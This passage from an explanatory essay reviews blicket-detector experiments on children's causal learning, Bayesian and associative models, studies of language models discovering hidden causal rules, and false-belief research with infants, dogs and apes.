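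The 4-year-olds showed backwards blocking only after the first kind of training, while the 5-year-olds showed it in all three groups. This suggests that 4-year-olds can make the inference when the evidence is clear enough. But the three groups included only 26 children of that age in total, and the estimate of how much the first kind of training helped was extremely imprecise.

Beaton and Benton also compared the children's answers with those of a Bayesian model and an associative network. The Bayesian model came closer for the 5-year-olds in every group and for the 4-year-olds who had the useful training. The network came closer for the other 4-year-olds, but only slightly. Among those with no training, its typical error was 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the Bayesian model. The network also needed at least 200 adjustments to learn from events that the children had seen a handful of times.

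Older children's judgements don't always fit a Bayesian model either. In *Don’t throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater* (2024), Benton, Kamper and colleagues showed 5- and 6-year-olds three objects setting off a machine together. The children revised their judgements after learning more about one of the objects, but not after learning more about two. An associative model fitted both sets of answers better than a Bayesian one.

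Memory limits could explain this. With four objects, an associative learner must track the strengths of four associations, while a Bayesian learner who considers every combination of causes must track 16 possibilities. Benton and colleagues suggest that children can reason in both ways and fall back on associations when there is too much to remember. If so, a failure with many objects is weak evidence of what the same children can do with two.

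### The associative reply

A different associative rule can also produce backwards blocking. In 1994 Van Hamme and Wasserman proposed that an absent object's strength changes too, in the opposite direction to that of the objects present. Suppose the absent object's strength changes half as fast. After A and B have worked together, each has a strength of 0.5. B then drops to 0.375 if A works alone, or rises to 0.625 if A fails alone. The differences are smaller than in the Bayesian calculation but in the same direction.

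So backwards blocking counts against the original Rescorla-Wagner rule but doesn't rule out other associative explanations. *Maybe this old dinosaur isn't extinct* (2011) argues that such explanations have advantages over Bayesian ones, and that Bayesian models have added little to our understanding of how people reason about causes.

To separate the two accounts, Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik varied how common blickets were. They took 12 identical blocks from a box and tried them on the machine. For some children 2 of the 12 activated it, and for others 10 did. The researchers then took two new blocks, A and B, from the same box. A and B activated the machine twice when placed on it together, and A also activated it alone.

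The events involving A and B were the same for both groups, so a rule that learns only from those events gives B the same strength in each group, whether or not it updates its estimates for absent objects. A Bayesian learner returns B to its starting probability, about 1/6 for one group and 5/6 for the other.

Almost all the children said that A was a blicket. Four-year-olds tended to say that B was one too if blickets were common, and that it was not if they were rare. Three-year-olds gave similar answers whether blickets were common or rare. In later work, Sobel and Sarah Munro found that children took into account how common blickets were only if they understood that blickets made the machine go. That is hard to explain if the children were just carrying over a habit of saying yes or no.

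An associationist can still reply that the new blocks inherited some of the old blocks' associative strength because they looked just like them. Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues accept in *Bayes and blickets* (2011) that an associative model with such additions might fit the results, but they think it would be more complicated than the Bayesian one.

They also considered another explanation, that children deduce what they can and consider how common blickets are only when deduction can't give an answer. This shortcut would give the right answers in backwards blocking, where seeing A work alone shows that A is a blicket but leaves B uncertain. Griffiths and colleagues therefore designed a test in which no block appeared alone. Sixteen 4-year-olds first learned that blickets were rare. They saw A and B work together, then A and C. Then they saw a new pair, X and Y, work together once.

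The table compares their answers with the Bayesian prediction, assuming 1 block in 6 is a blicket, and with the Rescorla-Wagner prediction at the same learning rate as before.

| | A | B | C | X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children who said it was a blicket | 87% | 63% | 50% | 87% |
| Bayesian probability | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Rescorla-Wagner strength | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The children doubted B and C more than X and Y. A Bayesian learner would do the same, because A offers a single explanation for both events involving B and C. Deduction alone would not produce that difference. But neither model fits well. The children accepted X and Y as readily as A, which makes sense if they said yes to anything more likely than not. In that case, nearly all of them should have rejected B and C, but at least half did not. With so few children, the difference between A and B could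 also be chance.

Adults can rate how likely something is, so researchers can compare their judgments more closely with the Bayesian model. Griffiths and colleagues told 60 students that some pencils contained "super lead" and that a disguised coffee maker could detect it. The researchers varied the proportion of super pencils from 1/6 to 5/6. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the model's predictions, even though the researchers had not adjusted the model to fit the ratings. So far, the evidence for the Bayesian account is much stronger for adults than for children.

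### What kind of machine is it?

Griffiths and colleagues also varied how reliable the detector was. Twelve 4-year-olds first watched a detector that responded consistently, and another 12 watched an erratic one. All of them then saw object A activate the detector alone, object B fail to activate it alone, and the two activate it together twice. A single failure is weak evidence against B if the detector is erratic, and children who had watched the erratic detector called B a blicket 79% of the time, compared with 8% for those who had watched the consistent one.

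The blocks within each set differed in shape and colour, so resemblance to earlier blocks is a less likely explanation here. But children who had seen blickets fail might have accepted anything that went with the music most of the time, as B did.

An overhypothesis is psychologists' term for an abstract belief about what kind of rule holds in a domain, which narrows the specific hypotheses worth considering. For example, a child who learns that a machine is erratic has learned something about how it will respond to any block. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the philosopher Nelson Goodman in 1955 and its mathematical treatment to Charles Kemp and colleagues in 2007. In Goodman's example, every bag of marbles you have emptied held marbles of a single colour. If you then draw a red marble from a new bag, you can infer that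 the rest are red.

Christopher Lucas, Sophie Bridgers, Thomas Griffiths and Gopnik used the blicket detector in 2014 to test whether children form overhypotheses about how causes combine. A machine can follow a disjunctive rule, under which any one blicket sets it off, or a conjunctive rule, under which it needs several together. Some preschoolers and adults first saw evidence for a disjunctive rule, while others first saw blocks that did nothing alone and one pair that set off the machine.

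Everyone then saw the same events with new blocks. D alone failed to set off the machine three times, E alone failed once, and D and F together set it off. Under a disjunctive rule, D's failures show that it is not a blicket, so F must have set off the machine. Under a conjunctive rule, D failed only because it needed another blicket, so D and F are both blickets. Since the events are the same in both cases, learners can only judge D differently if they carried over the form of the rule from the earlier blocks.

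The preschoolers did this more readily than the adults. After seeing evidence for a conjunctive rule, they tended to accept D as a blicket, while adults often accepted only F. The children were less willing to accept D after evidence for a disjunctive rule, so they were not just saying yes to everything.

In 2017 Gopnik and colleagues followed this change from early childhood to adulthood. Preschoolers accepted the machine's unusual rule most readily, followed by school-age children, and then by adolescents and adults. When asked to explain people's behavior, however, preschoolers and adolescents were more flexible than 6-year-olds and adults. A general decline in learning with age would not produce this second pattern.

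The most likely reason adults struggle with the machine is that they have met many disjunctive devices, which need only one thing to set them off. Suppose that what people see in training is nine times as probable under a conjunctive rule as under a disjunctive one, because a disjunctive machine would have had to malfunction to produce it. A child who initially thinks the two rules equally likely will then be 90% sure that the rule is conjunctive. An adult who initially thinks the disjunctive rule 19 times as likely will be only 32% sure. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs, and the adult's is a good one for most machines outside a laboratory.

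Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, note that researchers have found the adults' difficulty in several cultures, but that adults do much better when they can choose what to test.

### Children's own experiments

A learner who intervenes can create evidence that watching would never provide. Schulz, Gopnik and Glymour (2007) used a toy with a switch and two gears, A and B, that turned at the same time. The switch might turn A, which then turned B, or it might turn B, which then turned A. It might turn each gear separately, or the gears might turn only when both were in place. The gears are perfectly associated in all four cases. Taking one gear off and flipping the switch shows which case applies.

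| How the toy works | A turns with B removed | B turns with A removed |
|---|---|---|
| The switch turns A, and A turns B | yes | no |
| The switch turns B, and B turns A | no | yes |
| The switch turns each gear separately | yes | yes |
| Each gear needs the other | no | no |

Preschoolers who saw the results of removing the gears could work out how the toy was built. Given a description of how it was built, they could also predict what removing a gear would do. This is a better test than most blicket tests because the strength of association between the gears could not have helped the children. When they played freely with the toy, they often produced the evidence they needed to work out its structure. But this may have been accidental, since a child who keeps pulling gears off and flipping the switch will eventually try the informative combinations.

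Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Schulz (2011) tested whether children experiment more when there is something to find out. Preschoolers watched an adult put beads on a machine one at a time. For some children every bead worked, and for others only half did. The adult then set off the machine with two joined beads. Children who had seen every bead work had nothing left to learn about the pair. For the others, the first bead, the second or both could have worked, and testing one alone would rule out at least one of those possibilities.

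The children could then play with a pair of beads that could be pulled apart and another pair that was glued together. Those who had seen some beads fail were much more likely to separate the first pair and test each bead on its own. Both groups had watched the adult test single beads, so imitation does not explain the difference.

In a second experiment the children had only a glued pair of beads. Some of those who did not know whether both beads worked stood the pair on end so that only one bead touched the machine, then turned it over to try the other, though nobody had shown them how. Children in the other group had the same beads but rarely did this, so the children who did it were probably not doing it just for fun. Gopnik (2012) argues in *Scientific Thinking in Young Children* that preschoolers test hypotheses against data much as scientists do. Cook's experiments support this better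 than free play with the gears does, because the children adjusted their tests to what they did not know.

Two-year-olds can learn that one event predicts another, and look towards the place where the second will happen, without trying to make the first happen to get the second. Most children of nearly four do try. Two-year-olds also try if they have seen a person start the first event, if the objects touch each other, or if an adult describes the events in causal language. Experiments with the blicket detector usually meet all three conditions, because a person places a block directly on the machine and says that blickets make it go. Children who do well in these experiments may therefore still treat many other regularities only as ways to predict events.

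## Can language models discover a cause they have not read about?

A language model is trained to predict text, so, like a two-year-old, it may use many regularities only to predict events. Its training text also contains many explanations of causes, which it can repeat when someone asks about rain or umbrellas. But it can't learn from that text which blocks are blickets, because the experimenter decides that anew each time.

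### Describing the evidence to a model

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) put the detector on a screen so that both children and computer programs could use it. They showed 85 children aged 4 and 5 a video of two detectors, then let them experiment with a third detector and three new objects, two of which were blickets. For some children, the video made it clear that one detector needed two blickets together (a conjunctive rule) and the other needed only one (a disjunctive rule). Of these children, 71% then produced enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of those whose video left the rules unclear.

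The children first lit up the detector within about 25 seconds on average but kept experimenting for around three minutes, whichever rule it followed. About two-thirds of them tried the same objects in a different order, although order made no difference.

In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), Kosoy, Chan and colleagues gave two early language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, a written description of what the children had seen. The description also included a full set of tests on the new detector, so the models did not have to explore. GPT-3 named every real blicket but added up to seven wrong objects, some from the other detectors. PaLM named only objects from the new detector but did worse when the description left open which rules were possible. The researchers reported only one answer for each version, so these results are weak evidence.

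Kosoy and colleagues had more data on reinforcement learning programs, which try actions and adjust to raise a score. After up to 120,000 games, these programs could identify the blickets in arrangements they had practised, but they did badly on arrangements kept out of training. In those, they could soon tell whether the detector was conjunctive or disjunctive, but not which objects were blickets. The researchers concluded that the programs had mostly memorised patterns, although there were so few possible arrangements that the programs may have had too little to generalise from.

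The simplest form of imitation did no better. A program that learned to repeat the moves in recorded games scored about the same as guessing, because the same move can be informative under one rule and useless under the other. A more elaborate imitation program, which also used the score each recorded game had earned, reached 2.37 out of 3 when the recordings began with 15 random tests, but at best 0.74 when they came from programs that had trained on the task. Those programs tended to stop testing too soon, so their recordings contained less evidence.

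*Comparing Machines and Children* (Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues, 2023) reports that in pilot work LaMDA, a Google language model, cited blicket papers in its answers. The word "blicket" is new to children but appeared often in LaMDA's training data, so the researchers changed it to "Zerpda". LaMDA then identified the Zerpda as a bright blue wig. On a scale up to 5, where 5 means doing as well as a child, LaMDA averaged 1.34 on causal reasoning and 4.33 on social and moral questions.

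LaMDA was also tested on the two-gear toy that Schulz and colleagues had given to preschoolers. It scored 3.42 when one gear pushed the other and 2.02 when each gear depended on the other. LaMDA's answers, unlike the preschoolers', seemed to favour the kind of mechanism that people describe most often.

### Letting the model choose the tests

The researchers had supplied these language models with all the evidence. A learner may be able to use good evidence without knowing how to get it, so GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues turned the task into a text game in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025). The model puts objects on the machine or takes them off, one at a time, and reads whether the light is on. After at most 32 moves, it has to say which objects are blickets. Each game has four or eight objects, and two of them are blickets.

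The models, which included GPT-4o (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), tended to do worse when the rule was conjunctive, especially with eight objects. A program that always chose the move it expected to be most informative solved both kinds of game every time, in a similar number of moves, so the conjunctive games were not harder in themselves. Some of the language models explored less efficiently than a program that moved at random.

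A model could fail because it ran poor tests or because it drew the wrong conclusion from good ones. To separate these explanations, GX-Chen and colleagues gave every model the same test records. All the models did better on conjunctive games with a record of the ideal program's tests than with a record of GPT-4o's. But only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, even though the ideal program's record left just one possible answer. The failures therefore came from both poor testing and poor inference.

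The researchers also repeated Lucas and colleagues' experiment, in which preschoolers accepted an unusual conjunctive rule more readily than adults. Most of the models answered like the adults and kept treating the machine as disjunctive after seeing evidence that it was not.

GX-Chen and colleagues saw another sign of bias in how long the models explored. The models stopped sooner when the rule was disjunctive, while children explored equally under both rules. This evidence is weaker, because stopping sooner may just be efficient. Kosoy and colleagues found that even ideal explorers needed fewer tests for a disjunctive detector in the three-object game the children had played.

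The bias was fairly easy to remove. GX-Chen and colleagues had a model list many hypotheses before it started, treat them as equally likely, and choose moves to eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, it did as well on conjunctive games as on disjunctive ones. The model could evidently work with a conjunctive rule but rarely considered one unprompted, much as 5-year-olds can make a hook once someone gives them the idea.

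GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have inherited the bias from text written by adults. If so, they might share adults' other causal biases. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) tested this by asking more than 20 models about two independent causes of one effect. Suppose either rain or a sprinkler can wet a lawn. If the lawn is wet and you learn that it rained, the sprinkler becomes less likely to have been on. People make this adjustment, but not by enough. They also tend to treat one cause as a sign of the other, even when told the two are unrelated.

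Most of the models made a larger adjustment than people did and kept the two causes separate, so training on human text doesn't pass on every human bias. Dettki and colleagues also replaced the names of the causes with random strings of characters, so the models could not rely on what they had read about them. But the researchers told the models that either cause was enough, so the result doesn't show why models overlook conjunctive rules when they have to find the rule themselves.

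### The nexiom machine

Samiei and colleagues gave adults and newer models the same task. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that participants would be less likely to draw on what they knew about blickets. Any number of the four objects could be nexioms, which allowed 16 possible sets. Each set could follow a conjunctive or a disjunctive rule, so there were 32 possible explanations at the start. In fact there were always two nexioms.

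The researchers measured how much each test taught a participant by how far it narrowed down these explanations:

information gain in bits = log₂(explanations possible before the test ÷ explanations possible after it)

A test that rules out half the explanations gives 1 bit of information, and narrowing 32 explanations to one takes 5 bits. Suppose the first test puts objects 1 and 2 on the machine. Under a disjunctive rule, the machine lights up if at least one of them is a nexiom, which is true of 12 of the 16 possible sets of nexioms. Under a conjunctive rule, it lights up only if every nexiom is on it, which is true of 4 sets: object 1 alone, object 2 alone, both, or no nexioms at all. (The last case is odd, but the count of 32 includes it.) The machine therefore lights up under 16 of the 32 explanations, so the test gives 1 bit whether or not it lights up.

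Testing object 1 alone is less reliable. The machine would light up under 10 of the 32 explanations, so seeing it light up gives 1.68 bits of information. Seeing no light, the more likely result, gives only 0.54 bits.

The same arithmetic shows why conjunctive machines take longer for people who begin by testing single objects. On a disjunctive machine, testing each of the four objects alone leaves only one explanation, because the two nexioms light up the machine and the others don't. On a conjunctive machine, all four tests fail and 12 explanations remain, so even a learner with no bias would need more tests.

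Samiei and colleagues let 102 adults test whatever they liked and stop when they were ready. They paired each adult with someone who only watched the tests and results, a design psychologists call a yoked control. Both members of a pair see the same evidence, so any difference between them must come from choosing the tests. On conjunctive machines, 69% of the people who chose their own tests named exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. This suggests that adults' earlier failures with conjunctive rules came partly from having to learn from someone else's tests.

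A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of a partner's. This checked whether people gain from choosing tests because planning makes them think harder. Only 12% of the group named the right objects on conjunctive machines, so planning a test without seeing its result did not help. It may have done harm, because people had one test in mind while trying to interpret another.

Six language models played the active version, with 24 games under each rule. The table shows how often the adults and models found both the right objects and the right rule, and how many tests they used in the conjunctive games they solved.

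| | Conjunctive games solved | Disjunctive games solved | Average tests in solved conjunctive games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 13.8 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 7.5 |
| deepseek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 12.0 |

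GPT-5 (2025) found the answer in 46 of 48 games. It did better than the average adult under both rules and used slightly fewer tests on conjunctive machines. In the 24 games under each rule, each model played six arrangements four times, at a setting that keeps its answers as consistent as possible. These games are therefore weaker evidence than results from 24 different people. Even so, GPT-5 clearly could discover a cause nobody had told it about.

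Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally fell short of the top human performers on conjunctive machines. But no model could have beaten these people on accuracy, because the researchers picked them, six for each rule, for getting everything right. Comparing the number of tests is fairer. The six people picked for the conjunctive rule used 8.5 on average, fewer than GPT-5, although they may partly have been lucky.

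Adults averaged 9.6 tests on conjunctive machines, while those who solved them averaged 11.2. The 17 who failed must therefore have stopped after about six on average, roughly as many as people used on disjunctive machines.

All six models, like the adults, had more trouble with the conjunctive rule than with the disjunctive one. The gap was 8 percentage points for GPT-5, 27 for the adults and 67 for deepseek-reasoner, so learning from human text does not produce a fixed disjunctive bias. The researchers did not run a yoked version with models, which would have shown whether a model learns more from tests it chose itself.

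### Changing the rule partway through

Alderete and colleagues at the company Amigo AI found the standard task too easy to be informative, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) identified the blickets and the rule every time. They had told the model that the machine was a blicket detector and that the rule would be conjunctive or disjunctive, so it did not have to think of either possibility itself.

They then changed the rule without warning. The machine might need A and B together until it had lit up three times, then respond to C alone. A learner that had memorised a procedure for finding blickets would have to notice that its answer no longer worked and start again.

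Claude gave the right answer in 96 of 110 games. In 12 of the other 14, it answered immediately after the third success, when the rule had just changed but no evidence of the change had appeared yet. It saw such evidence in 81 games and got 79 of them right.

Claude had more difficulty when the new rule required three of the five objects together. It was right in 22 of the 30 games where it saw evidence of the change. In the other eight, it named all five objects. Putting all five on the machine lights it up, so Claude may have found a combination that worked without finding out which objects were unnecessary.

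The researchers also wrote software that led the model through stages such as testing combinations and reviewing its hypotheses. With this software, Claude solved 31 of the 33 games in which it saw evidence of the harder change. The improvement is promising, but the groups were small, and the researchers had already seen early results when they decided to count only these games.

Two further changes made the task harder for the model. When the right objects worked only 70% of the time, it solved about 77% of games, and the software did not help. When the objects had to go on in a particular order, its results ranged from near-perfect in one set-up to 20% in another. The children in Kosoy's experiment often tried different orders without being given a reason to. That made them less efficient on a machine where order didn't matter, but it would have helped them when the order did matter.

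### Testing a guess by trying to break it

A learner can also waste tests by looking only for results that support its current guess, a habit known as confirmation bias. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear "yes", which teaches them little. If they try 1, 2, 3, which breaks their guess, they also hear "yes" and learn that their guess was wrong.

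Six of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right at their first attempt. For every test that fitted their own guess, they had made 1.79 that did not, compared with 0.24 for the others.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on similar puzzles with various hidden rules, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. All eleven proposed more numbers that fitted their guess than ones that didn't, and they found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. Models that tried harder to disprove their guesses tended to do better.

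Instructions that psychologists had designed to help people also helped the six models that reasoned step by step, raising their average success from 42% to 56%. One such instruction was to propose numbers with a property opposite to that of the last ones. The effects on the other five models were mixed.

Confirmation bias was only part of the problem. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B (2025) from 33% to 41%, even though the model then tried far fewer tests that didn't fit its guess. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a test fitting the guess can also prove it wrong when the true rule is narrower than the guess. If someone guesses "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", trying 1, 3, 5 will show the mistake. Wason's rule and most of the rules the models had to find were very broad, which made tests that fit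 the guess look less useful than they often are.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tested models on blicket tasks with four or eight objects. The instruction to think in opposites raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86% when the model used step-by-step reasoning. They also trained two Qwen3 models to reproduce tests that the same models had proposed in the number puzzles while following that instruction. Without the instruction, the trained models were better at finding blickets than before training, but not as good as untrained models that received it.

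### How much a learned strategy can explain

Which objects are blickets changes from game to game, so a model that finds them cannot have memorised the answer. It may still have learned how to look for them, since science textbooks explain how to change one thing at a time and decades of papers describe the blicket experiments in detail. Even if the objects were renamed, a model could recognise the puzzle by its structure. Developers can also train models directly on blicket puzzles. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of programs that generate training problems, can produce an unlimited number of them.

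A strategy learned in this way can still lead to real discoveries. The Qwen3 models learned to test better by reproducing examples about numbers, then used what they had learned to find causes that were not in those examples. Adults also learn from other people how to run a fair test, and we usually still credit them with what they discover. But if a model learned its strategy from people, its success doesn't show that it could have come up with the strategy itself. Cook's preschoolers, who worked out their own way to test glued beads, are better evidence that a learner can invent a strategy.

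A learner could also solve the nexiom machine as a logic puzzle, by listing 32 explanations and ruling out those that don't fit the results. Nothing outside the machine affects the light, and every result is visible. Real causes are often harder to find because something the learner cannot see affects the evidence. *CausalGame* (2026) tests models in games with this problem. In one, an agent designing drones sees only those that survive. If a hit to the engine always brings a drone down, the survivors will have undamaged engines, and an agent that trusts the pattern may decide that engines need no protection. None of the agents tested showed reliable causal thinking. Success with the nexiom machine is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do when its data are misleading.

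An agent can also make something work without knowing why it works. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents experimented on simulated biological control networks, each with a hidden fault. They could restore a network to its healthy state without correctly identifying the fault, sometimes even after obtaining the evidence needed to identify it. A test that checked only whether the network had recovered would have given them full credit. Samiei and colleagues guarded against this by requiring both the right objects and the right rule, since anyone can light up a nexiom machine by putting all four objects on it.

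## Does predicting what people do require understanding their minds?

Someone who thinks her keys are in her coat will search the coat, even if the keys are elsewhere. Her belief is a hidden cause of what she does. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people. But many predictions don't require this ability. If the keys are in the coat and their owner knows it, a child can predict the search just by knowing where the keys are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in 1978 that a convincing test needs somebody who is mistaken, because the belief and the facts lead to different predictions only when the belief is false.

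### Maxi's chocolate

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested whether children aged 3 to 9 could predict what someone with a mistaken belief would do, in what is now called the false-belief task. A boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child where he will look for the chocolate. The correct answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi believes the chocolate is still there, but a child who goes by where it actually is will say green. Each child heard two stories of this kind. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the right place both times, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds.

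Children can answer wrongly because they have lost track of the story, so experimenters also ask where Maxi first put the chocolate. They ask where it is now too, because a child who missed the move will say "blue" thinking the chocolate is still there, and will seem to understand Maxi's mistake.

In the true-belief version, Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, so he isn't mistaken about where it is. The rest of the story and the question stay the same. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) note that 3-year-olds typically pass this version and fail the false-belief one, so they can evidently follow such stories. But a child who always points to the chocolate will also pass the true-belief version. Bloom and German (2000) add that the false-belief task is hard even for a child who knows that beliefs can be false, because she has to keep two characters and two places in mind and realise that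 the question is where Maxi will look, not where he should.

Some older children who pass the false-belief task fail the true-belief version. They may be reasoning that someone who hasn't seen something doesn't know about it and will therefore look in the wrong place. With only two cupboards, the wrong place is the empty one, so this reasoning gives the correct answer on the false-belief task.

Medical Xpress (2021) describes a test of this idea. Researchers added a red box that never held the chocolate, so there were now two wrong answers. Young children chose the blue box half the time and the red box half the time. A child who understood what Maxi believed would have no reason to choose red. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür instead think older children fail the true-belief version because the question is so easy that they suspect a catch. That could be right, but it doesn't explain why children would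 choose the red box.

### A rule about where people look

Researchers test infants by recording where they look and for how long. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult reached for a toy in its actual location, which she could not have known. The infants seemed to expect her to act on her false belief about where it was, more than two years before most children pass the spoken task.

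Perner and Ted Ruffman replied the same year that the infants might only have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. An infant could learn this rule by watching people search, and anyone who follows it can get the right answer about Maxi without knowing what a belief is. Daniel Povinelli had made a similar argument about chimpanzees.

Testing with new objects, hiding places or people doesn't help much here, because the rule about where people look applies to all of them. Buttelmann (2014) used a different kind of situation. 18-month-olds first saw that certain boxes contained toy blocks. An experimenter later reached for one of these boxes, which now contained a spoon, and the infants could hand her either a block or a spoon. Their choice depended on whether she knew about the spoon. The rule about where people look doesn't cover this case, but a critic can easily add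 another, such as "people who reach for a box want what was in it when they last looked."

The critic can always propose such a rule because the experimenter has to show the infant whether the adult knows. The adult leaves the room, turns her back or covers her eyes, and the rule can refer to any of these actions. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) call the use of such rules behaviour reading, meaning prediction from what an observer can see, such as open eyes and a body facing the object.

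Some results look more like infants following a loose rule than understanding one person's mind. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* reports that infants seemed to attribute one person's belief to someone else. They could have done this by applying a rule such as "people look for an object where they last saw it" without keeping track of who had seen the object.

### The blindfold test

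In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way to remove the visible difference between someone who can see and someone who can't. The learner tries on goggles that are either opaque or see-through but look the same from outside, then watches someone else wear them. Nothing in the scene shows whether the wearer can see, so only learners who draw on their own experience with the goggles can tell.

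Infants tend to look where an adult turns to look. Earlier work had shown that 12-month-olds do this even when the adult's eyes are covered, but 18-month-olds mostly don't. In *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) used blindfolds to try to reverse both tendencies.

Some of the 96 infants aged 12 months spent several minutes playing a game in which an experimenter held an opaque cloth between the infant and a toy. Others played the same game with a cloth that had a window cut in it, and a third group played with a cloth lying flat on the table. The 72 infants aged 18 months had similar experiences, but a trick cloth replaced the windowed one. The trick cloth looked opaque from outside but was see-through when held up to the eyes, and many of the infants leaned backwards and forwards to try it out.

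The experimenter then put on a blindfold and turned four times towards one of two objects. Each time, infants scored 1 if they looked first at that object, −1 if they looked first at the other, and 0 if they looked at neither.

| Experience before the test | Average score at 12 months | Average score at 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque cloth blocked their view | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| They could see through the cloth | 0.69 | 1.04 |
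| Cloth lay flat on the table | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The 12-month-olds who had found that the cloth blocked their view followed the adult less than the other two groups. The 18-month-olds who had seen through the trick cloth followed her more. In every group she wore a blindfold that really was opaque, so while she had it on she couldn't respond to the infant's reactions the way Clever Hans's questioners had responded to his. The effects were modest, since even a score of 1.04 is far below the maximum of 4.

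Following someone's gaze involves what she can see, not what she believes. In 2011 Atsushi Senju and colleagues combined the blindfold with a false-belief task. Thirty-six 18-month-olds spent five minutes with either an opaque blindfold or a trick one, then watched a video of a woman sitting behind two windows, with a box in front of each. In the practice trials, the windows lit up and she reached through one for a toy. In the test, a puppet put the toy in the left-hand box. The woman put on a blindfold, the puppet took the toy away, and she removed the blindfold. The windows lit up again, and the researchers recorded which one the infant looked at first.

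| | Infant's blindfold was opaque | Infant's blindfold was see-through |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if the infant goes by what is visible in the video | left | left |
| Prediction if the infant works out what the woman could see | left | no preference |
| Infants who looked left first | 14 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

All the infants saw the same video, so a rule about covered eyes can't explain why the groups differed. The infants had also never seen themselves or anyone else act while wearing the trick blindfold. But Senju and colleagues accepted that the infants might have understood whether the woman could see without attributing a belief to her. An infant who knows when the woman last saw the toy can use the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

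Critics can also question whether the infants had any concept of seeing. *Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* argues that anyone with experience of opaque barriers may have learned that people don't interact with things on the other side of them. An infant who had found that the blindfold was a barrier could apply that rule to the woman. Meltzoff and Brooks had already considered a similar explanation, that infants learn about the blindfold and not about the woman's experience. They replied that something can block a view only if there is somebody to look, so even this infant has learned something about vision.

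Tests with animals suggest that knowing about a barrier isn't enough to work out what someone else can see. Lonardo and colleagues let dogs learn which of two tunnels had a transparent screen inside and which had an opaque one. When the experimenter sat out of sight and made chopping noises, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel they could see her through. But they were no more likely to follow her gaze through that tunnel than through the blocked one. In a second experiment, dogs did not prefer to steal food from the place she couldn't see.

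Great apes did better in some respects. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) showed apes a video like Senju's, with a man hiding behind a screen. Apes that had learned from experience that the screen was opaque spent more time looking at the box where he had last seen an object. But their first looks split 7 to 6 between the two boxes, so first looks did not separate the apes as they had separated Senju's infants.

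### How well the infant results have held up

The blindfold can exclude a rival explanation only if the effect is real, and Senju's method of recording where infants look in anticipation has done badly in replications. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018), Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues did not find the expected looks in 48 children aged 2 to 3 or in 78 children aged 25 months. Kulke (2018) describes attempts to repeat several such tasks. One worked, but it too failed once the researchers removed features that could have produced the result by other means. People's performance on one task also did little to predict their performance on another, which is odd if all the tasks measure the same ability.

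Other methods have had mixed results. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 children aged 24 months on four measures, and failed to replicate earlier findings from anticipatory looking and from a task based on communicating with an adult. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* reports a success over video calls. Infants watched cartoon rabbits that had true or false beliefs about where a toy was, and preferred to look at the rabbit that acted on its belief. When the belief was false, they spent about 57% of the time looking at that rabbit, where 50% would mean no preference.

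The largest study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and many colleagues, including Baillargeon, 2025), tested the simpler question of whether people look differently when watching someone who knows where an object is than when watching someone who doesn't. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not, although they could anticipate where a person with a goal would go.

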